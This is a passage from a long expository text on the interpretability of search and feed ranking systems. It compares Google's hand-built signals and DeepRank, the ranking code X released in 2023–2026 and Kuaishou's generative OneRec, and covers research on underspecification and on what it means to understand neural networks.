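Because of the logarithms, doubling a page's links always adds 0.5 points, whether it goes from 8 links to 16 or from 64 to 128. Guide A trails by 1 point, so it would need two doublings, to 256 links, to tie. An engineer can work this out without running any code. A real formula would need a minimum value for pages with no links or visits, since zero has no logarithm.

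The last column is the useful one for diagnosis. Review B scores higher than the guide on topicality but lower on quality, and without DeepRank the guide would lead by 0.5, so the engineer can conclude that DeepRank put the review first. If she thinks this is a mistake, she can cap DeepRank's signal at 0.9, and the guide will win by 17.5 to 17.4. But the cap would also affect other queries, including some where DeepRank is right, so she would have to test it before launch.

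The screen doesn't show why DeepRank gave the review 2.0. If Google had used DeepRank for the whole ranking, the engineer would see one unexplained number for each page. With the hand-built frame, only one row of the table is unexplained. How much she understands about a result then depends on how often that row determines the order.

### Splitting the learned score

Google has also tried to make DeepRank's signals easier to interpret. According to Kim, a system called eDeepRank tries to break signals based on language models into components. Nayak similarly said that engineers found they could decompose DeepRank's signals into ones that resembled the traditional signals. Combining the traditional signals with these "predicted" versions gave better results, so Google had a reason to do this besides transparency.

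In the example, eDeepRank might divide the review's 2.0 points into 1.2 for the words on the page, 0.5 for quality and 0.3 that fits no familiar signal. The engineer would learn that most of the points came from the text, perhaps because DeepRank treats "notebook test" as meaning much the same as "laptop review". She could then check whether that was sensible, but she still wouldn't know how the network arrived at 1.2.

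The components are also named for their resemblance to the old signals. It seems fair to call a component a word signal if it agrees with the old word signal on 99 queries out of 100, but engineers mostly investigate results that look wrong, and they may be investigating the one query where the two disagree. Neither engineer gave a figure for how closely the components match the old signals. Their accounts are good evidence that Google wants readable signals, but weak evidence that it has made them.

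### How much do the learned signals decide?

Kim said that almost every signal is hand-crafted, but that doesn't show how much influence those signals have. In the example, only one of the three signals is learned, and it decides which page comes first. Kim's list also omits RankEmbed, which is one of Google's main signals trained with language models, according to the notes of Nayak's call. The total number of signals is uncertain too. On the same day in 2023, Nayak spoke of "several hundred signals" in the morning and "maybe over a hundred" in the afternoon. He may have been counting different things, since a few top-level signals can contain many raw ones.

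Mehta asked whether Navboost's influence put it in the top 10 percent of signals, the top 25 percent or the top half. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it was important, but that he found it hard to rank signals. One can't switch off the index to measure its contribution, because without it there would be no results. This is a reasonable answer, but it also means that the person in charge of ranking had no simple account of what matters most in it.

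Learned models appear to have become more important over time. The 2019 presentation described RankBrain and DeepRank as having complementary strengths, but Nayak said that by 2023 DeepRank was taking over more of what RankBrain did. Google had also used MUM, a language model with about a thousand times as many parameters as BERT, in some 90 launches within a year. But Nayak said no part of Search relied entirely on one large model.

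MUM is too big and slow to run on every query, so Google uses it to train smaller models. One of these detects searches by people who may be suicidal, so that Google can show them a helpline. It has to tell such searches apart from, say, a search for a band with "suicide" in its name. Using MUM, Google doubled the number of crisis searches it caught in seven languages.

Kim used the same helpline box to show how much work goes into curves and thresholds. The two accounts fit together if the learned model estimates how likely a user is to be in crisis, and people decide how high the estimate must be before the box appears. The engineers can't explain each estimate, but they can choose which errors to risk. Lowering the threshold shows the helpline to more people in danger, but also to more fans of the band.

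### Predicting the effect of a change

Google has a quick way to predict what a change in ranking will do. Nayak described a set of about 15,000 queries whose results raters have already judged. To test a change, an engineer reruns the queries with it. Most of the results will be the same pages, perhaps in a different order, so raters need to judge only the new ones. If the change brings one new page into the results for 300 of the queries, raters make 300 judgments instead of the 150,000 needed to judge ten results for every query.

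This works equally well for a hand-written curve and for a neural network, so it gives readable signals no advantage. An engineer who understands the formula may think of better changes to try, but she learns their effect on quality the same way as an engineer who doesn't understand it.

Google warned in a 2019 presentation that changes which greatly improve raters' scores may not impress users, who can have years of experience with a subject that a rater has only minutes to grasp. Nayak replied that Google had tested whether the scores matter to people. Its experiments found that people searched more when the quality score was higher, even though nobody notices a typical change. The data scientists who ran the experiments cautioned that this might not hold for changes larger than those they had tested.

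Some faults come from the system as a whole and can arise without neural networks. In 2017 Google's engineers found that the query "San Diego to LAX train" took 3.69 seconds to load, compared with 0.57 seconds on Bing. Nayak said it looked like a bug, but he didn't know exactly what had happened. He attributed the general slowness to many teams adding images or features that users liked, each of which added a small delay. Google later limited how much delay each team could add.

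### Evidence from a dispute over data

Kim and Nayak gave their 2025 accounts to James Allan, a professor Google had hired as an expert. The court had found that Google held an illegal monopoly, and the parties were arguing over whether the company should have to share data with its competitors. Google had an interest in saying that its signals had taken years of work but would be easy to copy.

Both engineers made this argument. It gave Kim a reason to stress hand-crafting, because an outsider can work out a simple curve more easily than a neural network. For example, a rival with Google's click data could find the midpoint of the visit-time signal just by seeing where the effect of longer visits is steepest.

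Nayak's version weakens this suspicion somewhat. He thought competitors could approximate Google's ranking without knowing its signals, by training a deep model on its results. According to the US Department of Justice notes, even hundreds of queries with their results would be enough to approximate certain signals, and Google had trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month. If he is right, opaque systems are easy to copy too, and a rival could reproduce much of Google's ranking while understanding almost none of it.

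The claims about design deserve more trust than the claims about copying. The 2019 slide is evidence that Google had a policy of limiting deep learning, and Nayak demonstrated the debugging screen on a live query. Kim said that regression sets most of the curves, even though this made the signals sound less hand-crafted and so did not help his argument. His claim that the design gives Google an advantage over Bing has less support. Nayak testified that raters had scored Google about three to four points higher than Bing on Google's 100-point scale, but Google's larger index could explain the gap.

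Outsiders gained another source in May 2024, when internal documentation for some of Google's search software became public. It listed more than 14,000 attributes, or items of information the software can store about pages, sites, links and clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or incomplete.

Such a list, like the column headings of a table, names attributes without showing how they are used. If "links" is on the list, the ranking formula might give it a weight of 0.5, as in the laptop example, or zero. Google might have abandoned the attribute after one experiment, or might use it for something other than ranking. Kim made the same point about a leak of Google documents, which he said named components of the ranking system without giving the curves or thresholds. The Yandex leak was more informative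 in this respect because it included a formula with its weights.

In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its index data and some data on users' behaviour, including data behind RankEmbed, but no advertising data. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. The order covers data and leaves the ranking functions with Google, so he did not have to decide whether a hand-built frame makes a search engine easier to repair. Google appealed in January 2026.

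### Rebuilding around language models

The arrangement that Nayak defended in 2023 may not last. He said that by January 2025 Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, including retrieval, ranking and the results page, with language models in a more prominent role. One constraint was how long these models take to run.

In 2023 Google was testing written answers under the name "search generative experience". These became AI Overviews, which appear above the links. In 2025 the company added AI Mode, where users can hold a conversation instead of reading a list. Both were part of Google Search in 2026. The system fetches web pages and a language model writes an answer based on them, a method known as *retrieval-augmented generation*.

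A written answer is harder to diagnose than a ranking. Suppose review B warns that a laptop's battery lasts only three hours, and the answer recommends the laptop without mentioning this. The debugging screen could show why the system fetched the review but not why the language model left out the warning, because no score for the page records that choice. The engineer could give the model the same pages again to see whether the omission recurs, but she could not correct it by capping a row in a table.

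Some of these answers may also rely on fewer hand-built signals. FastSearch, a fast version of Google's search, supplies web pages to the Gemini app and to Google's cloud customers. Nayak cited FastSearch's quality as evidence of RankEmbed's, which suggests that FastSearch relies heavily on that one learned signal. If so, answers to rare questions depend most on RankEmbed even though it can perform poorly on them, and there are fewer hand-built signals to correct it.

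## Twitter, X and Kuaishou: from many parts to one network

Google's engineers kept their learned models inside a structure they could read, but X, called Twitter until 2023, has removed much of that kind of structure from its feed. Outsiders can follow the change unusually well because Twitter published a large study of its feed in 2021 and much of its ranking code in 2023, and X released the code for a replacement in 2026. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went further in 2025 with a single model that generates the list of videos to show.

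### What Twitter could measure in 2021

Twitter began using machine learning to rank its home feed in 2016. It left a random 1 percent of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts to find out whose posts the ranking amplified.

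They measured *amplification*, which compares the share of people who see a post on each feed. If 2 percent of the control group and 5 percent of people with the ranked feed see a post from some party on a given day, the party's amplification is 5/2 − 1, or 150 percent. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

The researchers followed 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically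 significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, they found no significant association between amplification and party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 users in a thousand on the old feed, with no overlap. Ranking doubles each politician's reach to 20. If one party's politicians still reach different users, the party's reach rises from 20 to 40, an amplification of 100 percent. If the other party's politicians have 10 users in common, that party reaches only 30 people, an amplification of 50 percent.

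The ranked feed probably had larger effects than the experiment measured, because people in the control group saw posts that people with the ranked feed had shared. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing.

Huszár and colleagues had years of randomized data and access to Twitter's systems. They could see that the feed favoured one side, but they could not determine why. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, and left the mechanism to further research. Twitter's ranking still had many separate parts, so a single enormous network can't explain why they didn't find the cause.

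Outside researchers later found one way such effects last. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, who randomly assigned X users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. While on the ranked feed, people had started following conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. QUT, an Australian university, reports that in what appears to be the same experiment, the ranked feed contained 2.9 percentage points more right-leaning content. The researchers learned this by observing what people saw and whom they followed, without access to the ranking model.

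### The system Twitter published in 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the company released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In an accompanying post, Twitter described a pipeline that ran about 5 billion times a day and picked roughly 1,500 candidates for each feed from hundreds of millions of posts.

About half of the posts people saw on Twitter came from accounts they followed. A model named Real Graph predicted how likely two users were to interact, and a logistic regression ranked the posts. For the other half, some programs used what a user's contacts had liked. Others used embeddings, including SimClusters, which sorted users and posts into 145,000 communities. A neural network with 48 million parameters then scored every candidate, using thousands of features to predict the probabilities of ten actions. Further rules adjusted the list.

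An engineer could check which source had supplied a post, which community it belonged to and what values its features had. But Twitter did not always maintain the parts that engineers could read. It acknowledged that it had not retrained the logistic regression for posts from followed accounts in several years.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the most informative part of the release was the set of weights on the predicted actions. Twitter combined the predictions in a weighted sum, as Facebook did. It adjusted the weights often, so it stored them separately from the code and had to publish them in their own file.

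According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. The newsletter helloai gives the weight for reporting a post as roughly −369. On this scale, a 0.1 percent chance of a report cancels out a 74 percent chance of a like. Some later descriptions put a reply at 27 likes, not 27 reposts. Twitter revised the file once soon after the release, which would explain the difference if the revision halved the weight on replies.

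The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warned that multiplying a score by 4 does not multiply reach by 4. Suppose a user scrolls far enough to see every post that scores above 3. The multiplier lifts one post from 1 to 4, so the user now sees it. A post lifted from 0.5 to 2 stays unseen, and a post that already scored 10 would have been seen anyway. Twitter could have measured the average effect with an A/B test, but nobody could work it out from the code alone.

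### Following the paid badge into the model

X released a large update of the same code in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined it from outside the company in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The code had about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end, so they started at the finished feed and traced each decision back to the program or data that produced it.

They found 13 places where running code depended on something X had not published. The missing pieces included the main ranking model and the real values of the 30 weights on predicted actions. Each weight had a default value of 0.0 and X set the real values elsewhere, so a reader could learn which actions the system predicted but not how it weighted them.

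The multipliers for subscribers no longer had any effect in 2025. Instead, X passed the author's paid status to the ranking model as an input. A reader in 2023 could find the multiplier of 4, but in the 2025 system the badge might raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference, depending on the model's other inputs. X's engineers could still test this by scoring the same posts with and without the badge, which is the evidence Bekavac and Mayer think researchers should request. The effect would vary between posts and could change whenever X retrained the model.

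The audit also found a lot of dead code. Files left over from 2023 referred to 36 settings that no longer existed in the release, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have reported mechanisms X had already abandoned if they had not checked which code could run. A new engineer at the company could easily make the same mistake.

X had also added Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, to label posts, for example as spam, violent or low quality. The released code did not define these labels. One label gave a post's political leaning, and the code used it only to count how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received. These counts would let X monitor something close to what Twitter measured in 2021, although the logging was off by default.

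Bekavac and Mayer couldn't observe the code running, so they can't tell which optional parts were active. Their audit may also describe a system that was used only briefly. Social Media Today quotes Musk as saying that the feed had been "purely AI" since November, two months after the September release. The audit does not cover the 2026 code.

### How X scores a post in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days, according to PPC Land, and X did so that month. A large update followed on 15 May. In the documentation, X (2026) claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and says that a transformer adapted from Grok now "does all the heavy lifting".

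A component named Thunder collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, finds posts from other accounts by turning the user's history and each post into embeddings and picking the posts that best match the history. Filters then remove posts such as those the user has already seen or those containing words the user has muted.

Phoenix also ranks posts. Its transformer reads a sequence of the user's past actions, such as liking one post and replying to another, much as Meta's HSTU does. It then predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on each candidate post. Four of these actions are negative: marking the post as not interesting, muting its author, blocking its author, and reporting the post. The post's score is a weighted sum of the 15 probabilities.

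The transformer can compare a candidate post with the user's history but not with other candidates, so a post gets the same score whichever posts are scored alongside it. X chose this design so that it could store and reuse scores. It also helps with diagnosis, because an engineer can rescore a single post without rebuilding the whole feed.

The embeddings are harder to trace. X looks them up by hashing, a method Google's ad engineers rejected in 2013, so several users or posts can share one row of a table. With a million rows, any two users have a one in a million chance of sharing a row. X uses more than one hash function. With two, the chance that two users share both rows falls to one in a trillion, though each row can still be shared by different users.

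| | Twitter, 2023 | X, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | Many sources, including searches of the social network and several kinds of embedding | Thunder and Phoenix, with more sources from May |
| Main input to ranking | Thousands of features | The user's sequence of actions |
| Ranking model | Network with 48 million parameters | Transformer adapted from Grok |
| Predicted actions | 10 | 15 |
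| Combining the predictions | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |

Twitter's description of its 2023 system shows that a neural network already weighted the features and predicted what each user would do. X removed the list of named quantities that engineers had chosen to feed into the network. Some press coverage exaggerated the difference. The heise online article *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* states that engineers had weighted the old features by hand, and a researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the 2023 system ranked posts by actual counts of likes and shares.

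### What people still decide at X

X's claim about hand-engineered features is true only for how it judges relevance. Its documentation lists ten filters that run before scoring and two that run after it, all with plain names and purposes. Another step adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

An *author diversity* step lowers the scores of each author's posts after the first. Suppose one author has posts scoring 1.0 and 0.9, and another has one scoring 0.7. If the rule halves the score of an author's second post, 0.9 becomes 0.45 and the other author's post moves up to second place. An engineer can fully explain this change in order without knowing why any of the posts got its original score.

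The weights matter most, and X withheld them in January "for security reasons", according to Engadget. The documentation showed that a block counts against a post but not how much. X also published no training data or trained model, so researchers could read the program but couldn't use it to rank posts. In *xAI*, an engineer's newsletter, Bessi (2026) counts 187 changed files in the May update, which added a small two-layer trained model that X calls a "mini" version of Phoenix. Outsiders can use it to see how the system runs, but it may have learned to rank posts differently from the production model.

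X released more files on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that they contained the working weights, and Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, confirms that they covered the system for filtering problematic content. Copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, so a 1 percent chance that a user copies the link counts as much as a 40 percent chance of a like. The release also revealed a bonus for new authors, which is a heuristic in the ordinary sense of the word, although X wrote in January that it had eliminated most heuristics.

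The May update had already added new sources of posts and separate classifiers for spam and other violations. Within four months, X's feed seems to have started to grow more complex, as Dandekar, the former Bing engineer, expects systems to do after a learned component replaces old rules.

Publishing code also doesn't prove that a company runs it. Musk promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would settle some questions that Bekavac and Mayer had to leave open.

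### Who has lost sight of the decisions?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions at X are moving beyond what "even the internal engineers" understand. He inferred this from the system's design, without inside knowledge of the company, but the paid badge shows how it can happen. Someone once wrote down the preference for accounts with the badge as a number, whereas the network that replaced that rule may or may not have learned the same preference.

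Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research makes a similar argument about politics in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He thinks populist and right-wing accounts provoke more replies and reposts, so a model trained on these actions will favour them without any instruction to do so. The argument is plausible, but he had no access to the trained model, and X can set negative weights on blocks and reports, which angry posts also provoke. An experiment could test whether those weights are large enough to offset this effect.

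### Kuaishou generates the list

Kuaishou's app has over 400 million daily users, who produce about 50 billion interactions a day, according to *PROMISE* (2026). In *OneRec* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues replaced the usual retrieval and ranking stages with one model that produces recommendations directly.

OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model writes a sentence. Each video has a code of a few symbols, and similar videos tend to have similar codes. The model takes the user's history as input and predicts the codes of the videos to show, one symbol at a time. If a code had three symbols with 1,000 possible values each, there would be a billion codes. The app handles over 100 million videos a day, so only about one code in ten would belong to a real video, and the model has to learn to avoid the rest.

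In this first version, the model generated a whole list for a session, so each choice could depend on the others. This is the opposite of X's design. If a post is missing from a feed on X, an engineer can look for the filter that removed it or the score that was too low. OneRec never scores most videos individually. An engineer could calculate how likely the model was to produce the missing video's code, but that probability would depend on the videos already in the list.

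Deng and colleagues report that OneRec raised watch time by 1.6 percent in the main part of the app, which they call substantial. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), OneRec used 28.8 percent of the available computing capacity, compared with 11 percent before, because the model doesn't have to pass data between stages. Its running cost was 10.6 percent of the old system's. These figures come from Kuaishou's own system, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Watch time is also a poor measure of whether people were glad to have watched.

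### A score that nobody sets directly

Kuaishou also changed how it scores videos. Like Facebook, it had combined predictions of several user actions in a formula designed by people. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a neural network that learns the combined score instead. Kuaishou calls this score the *P-Score*, short for preference score. The network can adapt the score to each user, so that an adjustment for one person doesn't make recommendations worse for others.

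OneRec then learns from the P-Score by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. For example, OneRec might generate four videos for a user, with P-Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Training then makes the video above the average of 0.4 more likely and the two below it less likely. A second reward encourages codes that belong to real videos. A third covers particular business needs and lets people at Kuaishou steer the model.

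People still weigh likes against watching to some extent, because the objective for the P-Score is a weighted sum with one term for each kind of action. In a simplified version, one score has to predict both liking a video and watching it to the end, and training minimizes the weighted sum of the two log losses. The best score is then the weighted average of the two rates.

| | Users who like it | Users who finish it | Score with weights 1 and 3 | Score with equal weights |
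|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video X | 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Video Y | 30% | 40% | 0.375 | 0.35 |

Video X has the higher score if finishing counts three times as much as liking, and video Y if they count equally. A person or a search procedure still has to choose between these weightings. An engineer at Facebook could edit a weight and see the new order at once, but at Kuaishou she would have to retrain the P-Score network and then train OneRec on the new scores. A real network also won't match the weighted average exactly, and it can weigh finishing and liking differently for each user, so she couldn't look up how much a like counts.

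Both steps can introduce errors. If the P-Score network overrates some kind of video, reinforcement learning will push OneRec towards recommending more of it. Engineers would then have to work out whether the error came from users' behaviour, the P-Score network or the recommender, whereas in the old system they could have started by reading the formula.

### Fewer parts, and less to read in each

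One reason to use a single network is that a system of many parts is hard to check. Bekavac and Mayer counted about 35 sources of posts from outside the user's own network in X's 2025 code. That makes about 595 pairs of sources that might overlap or interfere, and no engineer is likely to have checked them all. Any of a system's thousands of features can also go out of date unnoticed, like the stale table in Google's app store. A system that reads the raw history has far fewer inputs to watch, and X says dropping the features greatly simplified its data pipelines.

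Using one network also removes many of the boundaries between teams. When retrieval and ranking are separate, improving the retrieval model can make the final feed worse if the ranking model has adapted to the old candidates. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of problem in correction cascades. A model like OneRec trains the whole path from a user's history to the recommendation together, so no other team has to retrain its part afterwards. A smaller group of people may be able to understand more of how the system is built and trained.

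But replacing the parts with one network doesn't remove the interactions. A model that learns to favour short videos for commuters and long ones in the evening still combines the time of day with the length of the video, but it does so in its parameters, where nobody has named either quantity. An engineer can switch off one of several separate sources and see which posts disappear, whereas a transformer has no switch for "posts that my friends liked", even if it has learned something very similar.

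The boundaries between parts also limited the damage from a fault. If SimClusters put cooking fans in the wrong community, the error mostly affected posts that depended on those communities, and engineers could repair SimClusters while the other parts kept working. Retraining a single network to fix the cooking posts may also change what it shows to football fans, the same risk Bing's engineers took when they retrained their trees.

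How much a company loses by replacing separate parts with one network depends on what it could do with the parts. In 2021, Twitter's staff could inspect each named part and its features, but they still couldn't explain why the feed amplified the political right. Inspecting the parts would have helped far more with a narrower question, such as why one user kept seeing posts about cooking, so the single network is probably a real loss for that kind of diagnosis. For questions about the whole feed, Twitter's most informative evidence came from a random group of users whose feeds weren't ranked, and an experiment like that works just as well with a single network.

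X and Kuaishou also differ in how much of the ranking they leave to training. X still estimates separate probabilities for 15 actions and combines them using a published list of weights, so an engineer can see that a post ranked high because the model predicted that people would copy its link. Kuaishou's system learns how to combine the predictions as well. If the 1.6 percent gain in watch time came mainly from merging the stages, Kuaishou might have kept a readable score and lost little of that gain, but the published figures do not separate the effect of merging the stages from that of learning the final score.

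## Knowing how a model was trained and knowing what it learned

Kuaishou's engineers can't look up how much a like counts in the network that scores their videos, but they chose its data, architecture, objective and training rule. One defence of learned ranking is that engineers who know these four things have lost nothing essential. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give a good argument for this view in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, although they were writing about image recognition, the board game Go and the brain.

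Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that recognizes objects, and that teachers and students understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect every weight, but Lillicrap and Kording don't know anybody who feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Their explanation is that some skills have no short description. Tic-tac-toe does have one, since a player who follows three rules never loses, even though there are 255,168 possible games. People have long tried to reduce Go to rules in instruction books, with little success, because any short list leaves out rules that still matter. Recognizing objects takes a great many separate facts, such as that clowns often hold balloons, which nobody can derive from a principle.

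Ranking is similar. An engineer can't work out from a principle which of two yarn shops people will prefer, so a good ranker has to store an enormous number of such facts. This may help explain why boosted trees beat a weighted sum in Yahoo's 2010 competition.

Lillicrap and Kording also argue that the recipe is more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change a system. Someone who was given a trained network but didn't know how learning works could use it for its one task and little else. The repairs to Google's irreproducible ad networks and YouTube's unused experts support this argument, because engineers made both by changing the training, without having to interpret any weights.

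The defence is weaker on data. Lillicrap and Kording admit that if someone read out every training image and its label, the listener would not grasp the dataset as a whole. Similarly, a company that trains a model on a hundred billion ad impressions knows where the data came from and how it filtered them, but not everything they contain.

Lillicrap and Kording also treat a short description as necessary for understanding, which seems too strict a requirement for diagnosing problems. Nobody could summarize Navboost, Google's table of clicks, but an engineer can understand a single entry. A neural network usually spreads a fact over many weights that also help to store other facts, so an engineer has no single entry to look up. Lillicrap and Kording themselves call people's understanding of trained networks "massively more shallow" than their understanding of the training code, so both sides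 of the argument can cite them.

### Who can't see what

People suspected early on that learned rankers might be opaque to their makers. In December 2008, when Google still ranked pages with a formula, The Noisy Channel's *Transparency vs simplicity* described search systems that optimize an objective in a way opaque to users and "possibly even to the system developer".

In *How the machine ‘thinks’*, Burrell (2016) gives three distinct reasons people can't see how a system ranks or classifies things. A company may keep the method secret. People may lack the technical training to follow it. Or the model may be so large, and its mathematics so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with all the code can't follow it.

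Because of Google's secrecy, advertisers can't tell a new prediction from a new tuning, but its own engineers can. Lack of technical training can affect a system's owner too, because managers decide on launches and weights, and some of them couldn't read the training code. The opacity that comes from scale affects everyone, including the engineers. X became less secretive when it published its ranking code and weights in 2026, but that didn't make its transformer easier to understand.

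The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides the subject by what people can see. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) separates transparency of the algorithm, of the code that carries it out, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. Applied to ranking, this gives:

| Form of transparency | Hand-written ranker | Learned ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Engineers wrote the ranking function | Engineers wrote the training procedure, but not the ranking function it produced |
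| Code | Engineers can read it, though some rules may no longer run | The same is true of the training code |
| Run | The same signals give the same order | Two training runs can give different orders |

Creel wants people to seek the form of transparency that suits their task. An engineer looking for a dead setting needs to see the code, but one who wants to know why an ad lost an auction may need to know about the training run. The defence that engineers know how a model was trained covers the procedure and its code but not the run. Two of Google's ad models could come from the same recipe and still disagree because their runs differed.

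### One recipe, many functions

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere.

Suppose that in a ranker's training data, every page with many links also has many visits, and vice versa. A weighted sum could give 6 points for links and 0 for visits, 3 for each, or 0 for links and 6 for visits. All three versions give the popular pages 6 points, so they fit the data equally well. But a site that buys many links and attracts no visitors would get 6, 3 or 0 points, depending on the version. Gradient-based training moves both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two signals are always equal in the training data, so the version it produces depends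 on the weights' starting values.

Even a very simple model can have this problem. One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers. The transmission rate β is how many people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so the early data can determine only this difference. The figures below show two pairs of values that fit the same early data.

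| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 days | 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2 days | 0.1 | 1.5% |

An epidemiologist could explain every term in this model and still be wrong about the peak by a factor of ten. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same code and data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so most copies scored between about 17 and 22 percent. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its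 score on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two copies disagreed 16 percent of the time.

A larger model, trained first on 300 million images, was more accurate but had the same problem. Its standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the models' scores correlated with human judgments at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. Even an engineer who knew the training procedure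 perfectly could not have predicted how much a given model would rely on gender.

The length of training can also change what a network learns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorize its examples, and then it abruptly began to do well on new ones. The data, architecture and objective stayed the same throughout. The paper says research on the inner workings of such networks still lacks an agreed framework, so Lillicrap and Kording's 2019 verdict is not obsolete.

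None of these experiments involved ranking, but Google's ad engineers were considering the same problem when they imagined models A and B, which explained the same clicks differently. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) attribute the problem to a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those that training enforces. Engineers who know how a model was trained know only which requirements the training enforces.

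To learn about the rest, engineers need *stress tests*. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, all of which could be adapted to a ranker. Engineers could measure quality separately for rare queries, test the ranker on a collection with much more spam than usual, or change the date on a page and check that its score moves in the right direction. These tests give them evidence about the function itself, but only for the behaviour they thought of testing, and they have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model.

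### Evidence that connects a model to the world

The statistician Leo Breiman described a similar problem in ordinary regression. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he contrasted two groups of statisticians. One assumes a formula for how the data arose, fits it and interprets the coefficients. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a function by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman thought his profession relied far too heavily on the first approach. He warned that coefficients describe the model, so conclusions drawn from them may be wrong if the model represents nature poorly.

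He also noted that very different models often have almost the same error. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five signals from 30 for a formula. Several of the resulting formulas may predict about equally well but imply that different signals matter.

Google's search team before 2015 didn't fully belong to either group, because its engineers wrote functions they could interpret but tuned them to raise rater scores.

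The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that what she calls *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, is a greater obstacle to learning about the world from the model than its complexity. On her account, people can learn a good deal from an opaque model if independent evidence supports the connection, and without such evidence they may learn little even from a simple one.

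Facebook's 2018 feed change is a good example for her, because the value model was readable but the company had little evidence about how publishers would respond. Bing's randomized ad experiment was the reverse case, since it gave researchers good evidence about clicks and revenue but did not explain why people click.

Sullivan's argument is about understanding a phenomenon through a model, though, and engineers often have to understand the model itself. Good evidence about what shoppers want doesn't explain why an advertiser's ad lost yesterday's auction. Underspecification also means that this kind of evidence may not apply after the model is retrained. A team may show that one trained model responds sensibly to an ad's quality, but the next training run could produce a model that responds to something else.

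### Did owners understand the hand-written systems?

The claim that companies lost their understanding when they adopted learned models assumes that they had it before. Nayak's testimony suggests that Google understood its system well enough to diagnose problems. One measure of how well companies could predict the effect of a change is how often their ideas improve the product when they test them.

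Ron Kohavi, who led online experimentation at Microsoft, and his colleagues reported that about a third of the ideas tested across Microsoft improved the measure the team wanted to improve, about a third made no clear difference and about a third made it worse. They put the success rate at Bing and Google at only about 10 to 20 percent.

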